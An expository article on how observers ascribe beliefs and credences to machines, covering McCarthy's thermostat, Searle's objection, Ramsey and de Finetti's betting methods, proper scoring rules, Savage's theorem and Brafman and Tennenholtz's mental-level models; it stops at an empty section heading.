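# Ascribing beliefs and expectations to machines: definitions over observable alternatives and their limits

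## What it means to ascribe a belief to a machine

People often describe machines in terms of belief. A bank customer complains that the cash machine thinks her account is empty, and a programmer remarks that a program expects a date where the user typed a name. Each is making a belief ascription, a claim by an observer that a machine in a given state believes a given thing. Philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers have proposed definitions meant to make such claims precise enough to be right or wrong. Most of these definitions list the possible answers to a question and give a rule for determining, from the machine's behaviour or internal state, which answer it believes or how strongly it believes each.

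The smallest worked example is a thermostat, which the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) described in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. McCarthy, who invented the term "artificial intelligence", took a device that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. In the two-degree band between, the device leaves the heat as it is. He gave it one goal, that the room should be OK, and three sentences that it could believe:

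| Temperature at the thermostat | What the thermostat does | What it believes |
|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below the setting | Turns the heat on | "The room is too cold" |
| Within the two-degree band | Leaves the heat as it is | "The room is OK" |
| A degree or more above the setting | Turns the heat off | "The room is too hot" |

McCarthy wrote a table of this kind as a predicate, B(s, p), which is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. For each state of the thermostat, B is true for exactly one of the three sentences.

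McCarthy deliberately ascribes few beliefs to the thermostat. None of those in the table's last column mentions the furnace. In the middle band the heat may be on (the room is warming up) or off (the room is cooling down), but the ascribed belief is the same either way, so McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat no belief about whether the heat is on. He also ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and no belief that it believes the room is too hot. The observer supplies the wording of the three beliefs it does have. McCarthy saw no need to claim that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

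He also offered a slightly richer version, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He was not sure which version was better, but thought that anyone who wanted to consider errors in the thermometer would need to ascribe the separate belief about the actual temperature. Suppose the heat has gone off in a room at ten degrees. With the first table, an observer can report only that the thermostat believes the room is too hot, whether the thermometer wrongly read thirty or somebody had turned the dial down to five. The second version distinguishes a false belief about the temperature from an odd belief about what it should be.

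A thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut is a harder case, because nothing it does affects the heat any more. McCarthy wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, since ascribing that knowledge might well help whoever came to fix it. His justification, which he called an "excuse", was that we are entitled, in our own language, to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a certain collection of parts. This is a little uncomfortable, because what the thermostat knows now depends partly on what we take the object to be.

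### When an ascription is legitimate and when it is useful

McCarthy distinguished two tests for ascribing a belief to a machine. The ascription is legitimate if it tells us the same thing about the machine as it would tell us about a human being. It is useful if it makes the machine's structure, or what the machine has done or will do, easier to understand, or if it helps someone mend or improve the machine. He held that the thermostat passes the first test, and admitted that he insisted on this "partly as a provocation". It does poorly on the second, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning belief. The ascription has some use for thermostats as a class, because the same three-line table fits one that contains a metal strip and another that contains a chip. He thought ascribing beliefs helps most with machines whose structure we know very incompletely.

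Someone who has the complete listing of a program could in principle find out what it will do by simulating it, with no talk of belief at all. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs anyway:

- Even someone who knows the program usually cannot observe its state at a given moment, and a belief may be the easiest way to express what they do know about that state.
- The simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or require facts about the environment that nobody has in a suitable form.
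- Ascribed beliefs may support general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations could establish.
- The beliefs may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind, which makes debugging easier.
- The difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

He took an example of the debugging kind from his own heating system. One day when it was too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Likewise, someone whose program a shared computer refuses to run can ask whether the system believes he has used up his quota or has only just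 had his turn. He can often test these guesses while understanding very little of the system's internals.

McCarthy calls all six reasons epistemological. They come from limits on what an observer can find out, predict and generalise, so they leave open whether the machine has beliefs in some deeper sense.

McCarthy wrote that to have information, "we must have a space of possibilities", whether or not anyone has described it explicitly. Ascribing a belief to a machine conveys information only because it distinguishes the machine's present state from others: its past or future states, the states it would have been in under other conditions, or the states of other machines. For example, saying that a thermostat believes the room is too cold is informative because it could have believed two other things.

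McCarthy supplied the thermostat's space of possibilities himself, in three sentences. Few machines come with such a list. An observer may not know which possibilities a machine's states distinguish. Or the observer may have a list, but nobody can check which item on it is true. The machine may also group situations in a way that cuts across every item the observer thought of. What can anyone then correctly say the machine believes or expects, and could one definition cover all these cases?

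### The basic terms

The alternatives are the possible answers to a question, of which exactly one is true. A complete list of alternatives forms a partition, as "too cold", "OK" and "too hot" do for the state of the room. McCarthy's thermostat believes one alternative outright, but many machines are better described by credences. A credence is a degree of belief in one alternative, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the credences over a partition add up to 1. A weather program might give 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.3 to no rain. A machine's expectation is its credences in observations it has not yet received. For example, once the furnace is running, a thermostat with a memory might give 0.9 to the next reading being higher than the last. Mathematicians also use "expectation" to mean a probability-weighted average, also called the expected value.

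An alternative is observable to a person or machine that can check directly whether it is true. A quantity that the person or machine can only infer is a latent variable. The same thing can therefore be observable to one party and latent for another. McCarthy's heating system could not detect whether its commands had succeeded, so the stuck valve was latent for it, but the plumber could observe it. The machine's own state may also be latent for the person ascribing beliefs to it, which was the first of McCarthy's six reasons for ascribing them.

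The context of a belief is the task, wording, preceding text or environment in which someone tests for it. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot. On a cold window sill in the same room, the same control will "think" the room is cold.

Definitions of belief are either behavioural or structural. A behavioural definition is based on what the machine does or would do, so a thermostat believes the room is too cold if it turns the heat on. A structural definition is based on the machine's internal state, such as whether a metal strip has bent past a certain point. The two definitions agree on a working thermostat. If someone cuts the wires, the strip still bends but the heat stays off, and the behavioural definition has to rely on what the thermostat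 would do if the wires were intact.

McCarthy preferred to define beliefs by a machine's structure rather than its behaviour. He argued that something else in the mind may prevent a belief from producing behaviour, as when someone thinks a person thick-headed but is too polite to say so. He also argued that a behaviourist who tried to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities through behaviour would get nowhere, whereas someone who postulated a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure all at once would have predictions to test. Finally, he argued that a designer who builds a belief into a program to get some behaviour could have got the same behaviour in other ways, so the behaviour does not identify the belief. However, a structural definition such as the thermostat's table works for one known machine, and McCarthy thought it impossible to write one that covered every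 machine in every world.

### Three philosophical accounts of belief

Philosophers who write about human belief divide along similar lines. On a representational account, to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content, which plays the right role in reasoning and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a robot that stores a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O, and retrieves it when somebody asks what water is made of. On a dispositional account, belief depends on the pattern of actual and potential behaviour, whatever internal structure produces it. To believe it is raining is, roughly, to be disposed to act as though it is. If an alien became a competent tax lawyer, a dispositionalist would credit him with beliefs about filing dates regardless of what was in his head. Interpretationists also look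 to behaviour, but as an outside observer could make sense of it. According to Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from its physics or its design, but falls into a fairly simple pattern once the observer attributes beliefs and desires to it and assumes that it acts rationally on them. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would qualify.

The dispositional account faces a standard objection that matters a good deal for machines. Behaviour reveals a belief only to an observer who already knows something about the subject's other beliefs and desires, which the account was supposed to explain. For example, someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes the umbrella will keep her dry and wants to stay dry. McCarthy avoided this difficulty by ascribing a goal to the thermostat along with its beliefs. Interpretationists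 have a different problem. Dennett and Donald Davidson both conceded that two incompatible interpretations may fit a subject equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.

Representational accounts of belief have trouble drawing the line between systems that have beliefs and systems that don't. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's field and so guide them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. Fred Dretske held that a system represents the world by having parts whose function is to track features of it, so he could say that the magnets represent a direction. He denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, since they lack a rich, integrated set of such parts acquired partly by learning. But he considered it a question of terminology exactly how rich the set must be. A thermostat's metal strip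 seems to be in much the same position as the magnets.

### Searle's objection and McCarthy's reply

The philosopher John Searle thought that any theory of mind must distinguish things that have minds from things that don't, and that thermostats don't. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He quoted McCarthy's statement about thermostats and considered what it would mean if taken seriously. A hunk of metal on the wall would have beliefs in exactly the sense that our spouses and children have them, and so would the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch. Real beliefs, he wrote, have content and conditions under which they are satisfied, and they can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If thermostats have them, "the mind is everywhere", and having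 beliefs no longer separates the mental from the nonmental, the difference that a science of the mind was meant to explain.

Searle acknowledged that part of this is assertion. He stated without argument that the study of the mind begins from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies this is false. He also explained that we describe our tools in mental terms as a metaphor, because they are extensions of our purposes. He held that the difference between the mental and the non-mental must be intrinsic to the systems, because if it depended on the observer, anyone could treat hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental.

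McCarthy's main defence, already in the 1979 paper, was to ascribe mental qualities separately instead of bundling them into a concept of mind. He refused in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". He would be liberal about ascribing some qualities to primitive machines but conservative in the criteria for any particular one. On this policy, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without being capable of anxiety or superstition. In 1983 he added that if we used an all-or-nothing test that required most human qualities, we would conclude that present machines have no minds and lose the help of everyday psychology in understanding them.

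He also denied that belief would turn up everywhere. In McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) the condition is that ascribing beliefs must be the best way of expressing what someone knows about the system, and that the beliefs must satisfy axioms of the kind he had sketched the year before. Light switches and telephones do not meet it. Thermostats sometimes do, as when an adult tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1, which nobody would need if all sets had at most one member, but which a theory of number has to include. (In the 1983 article the thermostat is the number one, and zero is a stone.)

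This deals with the telephones but not, I think, with Searle's principle. "What someone knows" varies from person to person, and a heating engineer doesn't need the child's description. Whether the thermostat has beliefs would then depend on who is describing it. Searle would not allow that, because he wanted to know what a mind is. McCarthy could accept it, because he wanted a way to express information about machines.

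Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: it's too hot in here, it's too cold in here, and it's just right. Searle told the story as his favourite example of exaggerated claims for the computer. But the answer is modest, and McCarthy could list exactly three beliefs because he had drawn up the list himself.

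## Inferring belief from choices over listed alternatives

McCarthy's thermostat has only three possible actions, so it can only believe an alternative or not believe it. To ascribe a credence to a machine, an observer has to give it finer choices, traditionally by offering it bets. Frank Ramsey described this method in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti worked out his own version at about the same time. According to the chapter *The subjective theory*, de Finetti published first, in 1930, and Ramsey's paper appeared posthumously in 1931.

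### Bets and thresholds

Suppose a weather program can take or refuse a bet on rain tomorrow. If it takes the bet, it gains r points if it rains and loses 1 point if it stays dry. Assume that every point is worth the same to the program, and that it takes a bet whenever the expected value is above zero. If its credence in rain is p, the expected value is

p × r − (1 − p) × 1 = p(r + 1) − 1,

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). A program that takes the bet at even odds (r = 1) therefore has a credence in rain above 1/2. If it takes the bet at r = 3, all the observer learns is that its credence is above 1/4.

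One choice only puts the credence on one side of a threshold, but an observer can close in on it by varying r. With a program whose credence in rain is 0.7, the first four bets might go like this:

| Gain if it rains (r) | Threshold, 1/(r + 1) | The program's choice | Range left for its credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Takes the bet | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | Refuses | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3/5 | 0.625 | Takes the bet | 0.625 to 0.75 |
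| 5/11 | 0.6875 | Takes the bet | 0.6875 to 0.75 |

Each bet halves the range, so ten bets locate the credence to within a thousandth.

The program can also bet on dry weather, and its bets on rain and on dry weather have to be consistent. Suppose it would pay 0.7 points for a ticket worth 1 point if it rains, and 0.5 points for a ticket worth 1 point if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects 1.2 points and pays out exactly 1, whatever the weather. In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti argued in this way that credences over a partition must add up to 1. This requirement doesn't settle whether 0.7 is a sensible credence in rain.

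Betting odds also don't show how much evidence supports a credence. A program that has counted ten thousand flips of a coin and a program that has never encountered a coin may both be indifferent to a bet on heads at even odds, and an observer would ascribe a credence of 1/2 to each. Economists used to distinguish risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which they can't. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* traces the disappearance of this distinction to the practice of measuring belief by bets. If a bet can elicit a probability for any event, people can quantify any uncertainty, so it counts as risk.

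The threshold depends on the assumption that the program's tenth point is worth as much to it as its first. People don't value money like that, and a machine may not value its payoffs like that either. Ramsey wanted to measure values and credences from the same set of choices. He began with an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how good the subject finds a world. Take two outcomes that the subject values differently, at u and v. Offer a choice between "u if the proposition is true, v if it is false" and the same gamble with the outcomes swapped. If the subject doesn't mind which gamble it gets, its credence c in the proposition must be 1/2, a step that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* spells out. Indifference means that

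cu + (1 − c)v = cv + (1 − c)u, so (2c − 1)(u − v) = 0,

and u and v are different, so 2c − 1 must be zero.

Using a proposition to which the subject gives credence 1/2, the observer can look for an outcome that the subject would exchange for a gamble yielding u if the proposition is true and v if it is false. That outcome's value is halfway between the values of u and v. Repeating this builds up a scale of value. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the ratio between two differences in value is the same whichever zero and unit are chosen. Ramsey defined a credence as such a ratio. If the subject is indifferent between an outcome worth m for certain and a gamble worth b if it rains and w if it doesn't, its credence in rain is (m − w)/(b − w). For the weather program, b is r, w is −1 and m is 0 (no bet), which gives 1/(r + 1) again.

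Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that needs no ethically neutral propositions. In 1926 Ramsey took a credence to be a psychological fact about the subject, but in a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. The later view suits machines rather well, since a program can make consistent bets without storing a credence.

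### Scoring rules

If a machine can answer with a number, an observer can replace the series of bets with one question. A scoring rule pays the machine according to the credence it reports and what then happens. The rule is proper if the machine always expects to do best by reporting its actual credence. The quadratic rule is a common example. The program reports a credence x in rain and receives 1 − (1 − x)² points if it rains and 1 − x² if it doesn't. If its actual credence is p, it expects

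p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when x equals p. A program with a credence of 0.7 that reports 0.9 loses 0.04 points in expectation.

Some rules that look reasonable aren't proper. Suppose the program reports a probability x of rain and receives x points if it rains and 1 − x if it doesn't. If its credence in rain is 0.7, its expected score is 0.3 + 0.4x, which is highest when it reports 1. The report therefore shows only whether the program's credence in rain is above 0.5.

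The quadratic rule is equivalent to making many small bets at once. In the case of rain, tickets that pay 1 point per unit if it rains are on sale at every price from 0 to 1 point per unit. A program with a credence of 0.7 maximizes its expected gain by buying every ticket priced below 0.7 and none priced above it. If its report x commits it to buying every ticket priced below x, it gains x − x²/2 in total if it rains and loses x²/2 if it doesn't. Doubling both amounts and adding a fixed 1 point in dry weather gives the quadratic rule exactly.

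For a partition with many alternatives, observers often use the logarithmic rule instead, which scores the machine by the logarithm of the credence it reported for the true alternative. This rule is also proper. If the machine's credences are p₁, p₂ and so on, and it reports x₁, x₂ and so on, its expected score is p₁ log x₁ + p₂ log x₂ + …, and among reports that add up to 1 this sum is largest when each x equals the corresponding p.

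A scoring rule works only on a machine that aims to maximize its score. The machine must also be able to report a number, which a thermostat can't do. Language models can report numbers and take bets, and researchers have tested them both ways.

### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage worked out in full what conditions a person's choices must meet for an observer to recover credences and values from them. He took states, outcomes and acts as given. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates these with miners trapped in one of two shafts, A or B. The states are that the miners are in A and that they are in B. The decision-maker's possible acts are to block A, block B or block neither. There are three possible outcomes. All the miners survive if the decision-maker blocks the right shaft, all die if the decision-maker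 blocks the wrong one, and one dies if the decision-maker blocks neither.

If there are ten miners and a machine maximises the expected number of survivors, blocking neither is worth 9 and blocking A is worth 10 times the machine's credence that the miners are in A. A machine that blocks neither therefore has a credence in A between 0.1 and 0.9. This range is wide, and the machine faces the decision only once.

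Savage asked for much more than one decision. He defined an act as any assignment of outcomes to states, so two states and three outcomes make nine acts, six of them beyond the three available. One of the six kills all the miners wherever they are. Savage assumed that the subject could rank every act, including ones that nobody could ever carry out. His main axioms for this ranking are, in words:

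- The subject can compare any two acts, and its preferences don't go round in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcomes in dry weather, the preference between them depends only on their outcomes in rain. (This is the sure-thing principle, and it holds for any event, as the other axioms do.)
- An outcome that the subject prefers to another is also preferable given rain and given dry weather, as long as the subject doesn't rule that weather out.
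- If the subject would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads, it would rather do so whatever the prize.
- The subject prefers some outcome to some other.
- If the subject prefers one act to another, it is possible to divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one piece, however drastically, leaves that preference in place.

A further axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many outcomes. Savage proved that if a subject's choices satisfy all of these axioms, the subject ranks acts by expected utility, and the choices determine exactly one probability for each event. They also determine the utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Wilder, who studies how language models make decisions, cites the theorem for a mathematically precise account of belief. On this account, an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it had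 these probabilities, so we can call them its beliefs.

The axiom about fine divisions narrows the probability to a single number. Suppose the weather program regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin flips as equally good to bet on. The observer then offers it a choice between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if the flips produce one of a chosen set of sequences. A program with a credence of 0.7 prefers to bet on rain when the set has 716 sequences and on the coin when it has 717. These choices place its credence between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, and more flips narrow the range further. Because the prize is the same in both bets, the observer needn't know how much the program values it, whereas Ramsey's method required him to construct a scale of value first. However, the axiom requires infinitely many states.

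### Missing states and unsettled bets

An observer can infer a credence from a choice only if he knows what each option would yield in each state. If he leaves out a state, he can infer the wrong credence. Suppose the weather program must hand over its stake of 1 point before an even bet on rain, and the bookmaker might disappear if he loses. The program assigns probability 0.4 to dry weather, 0.45 to rain with the bookmaker honoring the bet, and 0.15 to rain with the bookmaker disappearing. The bet has an expected value of 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the program refuses it. An observer who has listed only rain and dry weather will conclude that its credence in rain is at most 0.5, when it is 0.6. Savage knew that nobody can list states in complete detail, and he applied his theory to "small worlds" simplified for the decision at hand.

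Somebody also has to be able to settle the bet. Suppose an observer offers a program points for correctly betting whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even. If the program expects that nobody will ever count them, it expects no points from either bet, so its choice doesn't show what it believes. Scoring rules have the same limit, because they can't award points until somebody finds out which alternative was true.

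A bet on rain measures a program's credence in the event that settles the bet, which may not be rain itself. Suppose the bet is settled by a rain gauge that misses one wet day in five and never records rain on a dry day. A program that knows this and has a credence of 0.7 in rain will bet as if its credence were 0.56, which is its credence that the gauge will record rain. The program need not be able to observe the rain, but whoever pays must observe something to settle the bet.

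### When the stakes matter more in some states

Suppose the observer has listed every state and can settle every bet. He may still get the credence wrong if the stakes are worth more to the machine in one state than in another. Take two solar-powered delivery robots that bet in units of battery charge. The first has a credence of 1/2 that tomorrow will be cloudy and 1/2 that it will be sunny, and a unit of charge is worth the same to it in either weather. The second has a credence of 1/4 in cloud and 3/4 in sun. Because its panels are useless under cloud, a unit of charge is worth three times as much to it on a cloudy day. Now offer each robot an act that pays x units if it is cloudy and y if it is sunny:

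| | Credences (cloudy, sunny) | Weights (cloudy, sunny) | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | ½x + ½y |
| Second robot | 1/4, 3/4 | 3, 1 | ¾x + ¾y |

The second robot's values are always one and a half times the first robot's, so both robots rank every possible act in the same order. Both bet on cloud whenever r is above 1, and the threshold formula gives each a credence of 1/2. The quadratic scoring rule doesn't distinguish them either, because the second robot also reports 1/2 to maximise its weighted score.

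In these choices, a credence always appears multiplied by a weight. So for any nonzero credences in cloud and sun, there are weights that produce all the first robot's choices.

This is consistent with Savage's theorem, even though the theorem yields a unique probability. The second robot satisfies his axioms, given that the first one does, because the two make identical choices. It prefers more charge to less in both kinds of weather, which is all the third axiom on the list requires. The theorem assigns both robots a credence of 1/2. That probability is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and these choices can't show whether it does.

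Ramsey imagined an experimenter who could do better because he had the power of the Almighty and could offer a subject whole courses of the world. This experimenter could let a coin decide the weather and ask each robot whether it would rather get its extra unit of charge if it is cloudy or if it is sunny. The first robot would have no preference, and the second would choose cloudy. An engineer who runs a robot in simulation has nearly this much control over its weather, but the robot would also have to believe that the coin decides the weather.

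An observer who sees only a machine's choices can always explain them with different combinations of beliefs and preferences. Wilder points out that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. He concludes that talk of belief is useful only when based on some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe or do. Finding out the machine's preferences first also narrows the possible explanations.

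### Belief as a set of worlds

The computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz built their "mental-level" models on that plan. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they asked what links a system's program or physical parts to its beliefs, and when we can treat an entity as having beliefs at all. They answered the first question by pointing to the system's actions. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997), they described building a model as constraint satisfaction, a search for beliefs, preferences and a decision strategy that fit both the agent's behaviour and what the observer already knows about it. To ascribe beliefs, the observer takes the goals and the decision rule as known, leaving only the beliefs to infer.

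Their models don't use credences. A machine's belief is the set of possible worlds that it takes into account when it decides. Its knowledge is different. The machine can't tell apart the worlds in which it would be in its current internal state, so it knows only what is true in all of them. Its belief is a nonempty subset of those worlds, possibly all of them, and can't include a world that conflicts with what the machine has already done.

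Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, describe a robot looking for a small can at one of three places, A, B or C. The robot knows its own position and can recognise the can from two metres away. Until then it doesn't know where the can is, but it may still believe that the can is at A or B. Its utility is 30 minus the distance it travels. If A is 11 metres away and B is 4 metres beyond A, the plan "go to A, then B if necessary" is worth 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The plan's value if the can is at C doesn't matter, because the robot doesn't take that possibility into account.

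To compare plans that do better in different worlds, the robot needs a decision rule. Two that Brafman and Tennenholtz mention are maximin, which picks the plan with the best worst case, and the principle of indifference, which picks the plan with the best average over the worlds in the belief. Suppose an observer knows that the robot uses maximin and sees it set off along a path that leans left, towards A and B. If the robot believed the can was in one particular place, it would head straight there. If it believed the can was at B or C, it would head further right, and if it thought all three places were possible, it would do better to go up the middle. The observer can therefore infer that the robot believes the can is at A or B. The same reasoning works if the robot uses the principle of indifference.

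This inference assumes that the machine always follows a plan that is best by its own beliefs, utilities and decision rule, which Brafman and Tennenholtz call the agency hypothesis. They defend it by arguing that people design machines for a purpose, so a machine acts as an agent of its designer. This is a good reason to think we know the goal of a can-finding robot, but a weaker one when a machine's goals came out of a training process that its designers only partly understood.

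### Three worlds and two actions

A small example shows how much depends on the decision rule. A machine may be in world 1, 2 or 3. The action "safe" pays 2 in every world, and the action "risky" pays 5 in world 1, 3 in world 2 and nothing in world 3. The machine has seven possible beliefs, one for each non-empty set of worlds:

| Worlds the machine takes into account | Maximin | Average over equally likely worlds |
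|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risky | Risky |
| 2 | Risky | Risky |
| 3 | Safe | Safe |
| 1, 2 | Risky | Risky |
| 1, 3 | Safe | Risky (2.5 against 2) |
| 2, 3 | Safe | Safe (1.5 against 2) |
| 1, 2, 3 | Safe | Risky (about 2.67 against 2) |

An observer who sees a maximin machine choose "risky" can conclude that it excludes world 3, where it would get nothing, but can't tell whether it takes world 1, world 2 or both into account. If the machine averages, the observer can't even conclude that it excludes world 3, because the 5 in world 1 can make up for getting nothing in world 3. Choosing "safe" reveals more about the averaging machine than about the maximin machine. It shows that the averaging machine takes world 3 into account and excludes world 1.

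To separate worlds 1 and 2, the observer can offer a choice between "safe" and a new action that yields 5 in world 1, 1 in world 2 and nothing in world 3. A maximin machine chooses the new action only if world 1 is the only world it takes into account. But an observer watching a machine at work can't add choices and must rely on the ones that come up. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, describes a self-driving car trying to turn left across the path of another car. It can turn safely if the other car is fast but not if it is slow. It takes red cars to be fast and blue ones to be slow, and at a distance its sensor swaps the two colours, so at first it has a false belief about the other car. Its first move is one step forward whichever belief it has, so an observer learns nothing about the belief from that move. After the step, the car is close enough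 to see the right colour. The designer knows what the car believed at first because the designer fixed its possible beliefs in advance.

Observers may also be mistaken about the decision rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, give a set of payoffs for which four rules pick four different actions, even though all four take both worlds into account. One of these rules minimises regret, the shortfall from the best action available in a world. Another minimises the ratio of the best available payoff to the payoff received:

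| World 1 | World 2 | Rule that picks this action |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | Smallest worst-case regret |
| 40 | 20 | Smallest worst-case ratio |
| 30 | 21 | Maximin |
| 70 | 1 | Maximax (best best case) |

If the machine takes the last action listed, an observer who assumes that it uses maximin will conclude that it excludes world 2. But a machine that uses maximax would take that action while considering both worlds. If the machine takes the first action, no belief fits the assumption of maximin, because maximin would pick the last action if world 2 were excluded and the third otherwise.

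The averaging rule also depends on how the observer divides up the worlds. In the example with "safe" and "risky", suppose the observer splits world 3 into three worlds that differ only in some irrelevant detail. If the machine takes all five worlds into account, the average for "risky" falls to 8/5, and the machine now chooses "safe". Under the four rules in the table, however, adding a copy of a world already on the list never changes a preference, as Brafman and Tennenholtz note.

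### When some belief fits the choices

The 1994 paper described a class of "goal-seeking" agents to which an observer can always ascribe a belief. That theorem covered only utilities of 0 and 1, for goals that a machine either achieves or doesn't. In the axiomatization paper, Brafman and Tennenholtz extended the result to any known utilities for a machine that uses maximin. (They assume that no two utilities are equal, so the three 2s for "safe" would have to be something like 2, 2.1 and 2.2.)

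The observer needs to know how the machine would rank all its actions for every set of worlds that its information might leave open. The observer then looks for a plausibility ordering of the worlds under which the machine always considers only the most plausible worlds still open. The machine's choices reveal parts of this ordering. If the machine knows that it is in world 1 or world 3 and chooses "risky", it must be ignoring world 3, because a maximin machine that considered both worlds would choose "safe". It therefore treats world 1 as more plausible than world 3.

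Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that a suitable ordering exists exactly when the machine's choices meet two conditions. One is that the revealed ordering has no cycles. A machine fails this condition, and no belief of this kind explains its choices, if it ignores world 3 in favour of world 1 when choosing between "safe" and "risky", but ignores world 1 in favour of world 3 when choosing between two other actions.

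The other condition concerns choices made with more worlds open. A preference must still hold when the machine's information narrows to two of the most plausible worlds, if one of them is the world where the rejected action does worst. Suppose the machine prefers "safe" to "risky" with all three worlds open, its choices reveal none of them as more plausible than another, and "risky" does worst in world 3. The machine must then also prefer "safe" when it knows that it is in world 1 or 3, and when it knows that it is in world 2 or 3.

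These conditions apply only because the utilities are known. Brafman and Tennenholtz also report that if the observer may choose the utilities freely, each of the four rules can explain the same choices without a plausibility ordering as with one, by taking every open world into account. A maximin machine that chooses "risky" with all three worlds open may be ignoring world 3, or it may be considering world 3 but assigning little disutility to getting nothing there. This is the same problem as with the two robots, although this model has no credences.

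They also proved that maximin, regret and the ratio rule are interchangeable in the same sense. Each rule can produce any ranking of actions that the others produce, given different utilities. So an observer can't work out the decision rule from behaviour alone, and may not be able to learn the utilities separately from the rule. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a standard objection to maximin, in which one action yields 1 in each of a hundred worlds and another yields 1,000 in ninety-nine of them and nothing in the last. Maximin picks the first, which looks foolish. They reply that it looks foolish if the numbers are dollars, but that a utility has meaning only relative to a decision rule. If the numbers are utilities for a maximin machine, then getting nothing in the last world is that bad. This seems right, but it means that knowing what a machine is for isn't enough to know its utilities.

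### Predicting the next choice

Brafman and Tennenholtz predict a machine's next action in three steps. The observer ascribes a belief to the machine based on its behaviour so far, updates that belief with whatever the machine has observed since, and predicts the action that is best given the updated belief. The robot that believes the can is at A or B will keep going until it is close enough to see where the can is. If it then sees the can at B, it will rule out A and turn right.

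The updating step requires an assumption about how beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a belief "admissible" if it changes as little as the new information allows. When the information is compatible with some of the worlds the machine took into account, the machine keeps those and drops the rest. When the information rules all of them out, the machine may adopt any new belief that fits. For a machine that never forgets, this is equivalent to having a fixed ranking of the possible starting points and always believing the best-ranked ones that remain.

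Brafman and Tennenholtz show that this assumption is not very restrictive. Suppose the machine never forgets and its decision rule satisfies a version of the sure-thing principle, which says that an action that is best for one set of worlds and also best for another is best for the two together. Suppose too that an observer can ascribe some belief to the machine at the start, and at each point where new information rules out everything it believed. Then the observer can ascribe admissible beliefs to it throughout. They also give an algorithm that finds a belief that excludes as few worlds as possible. Its running time is at most proportional to i² × m × c, where i is the number of possible starting points, m is the number of internal states the machine may pass through, and c is the time needed to ascribe a belief in a single state.

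However, the theorem applies when the observer already knows what the machine does in every internal state. Someone making a prediction has seen only the first few actions, and several beliefs may fit those. The maximin machine that chose "risky" may take worlds 1 and 2 into account, or only world 1. Suppose it now learns that it isn't in world 1, and faces the same two actions again. If it took both worlds into account, its belief shrinks to world 2 and it will choose "risky" again. If it took only world 1 into account, it needs a new belief, which may well include world 3, and then it will choose "safe". The belief with the fewest assumptions includes both worlds, so an observer who relies on it will predict "risky" and may be wrong.

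Sometimes a machine does something that no optimal plan would include. Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, considers someone moving through a network of places from A towards a goal at G. The shortest route goes through D, but he goes to B, a dead end. If the observer assumes that the traveller chose the best route at the start and is sticking to it, no route fits, and the observer concludes that the traveller isn't rational. If the observer instead assumes that the traveller can reconsider on the way, the observer predicts that he will return to A. Both versions assume that the traveller knows the map. An observer who drops that assumption can still treat the traveller as rational by ascribing to him the false belief that B leads to G.

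## Recovering expectations from an agent that pursues many goals

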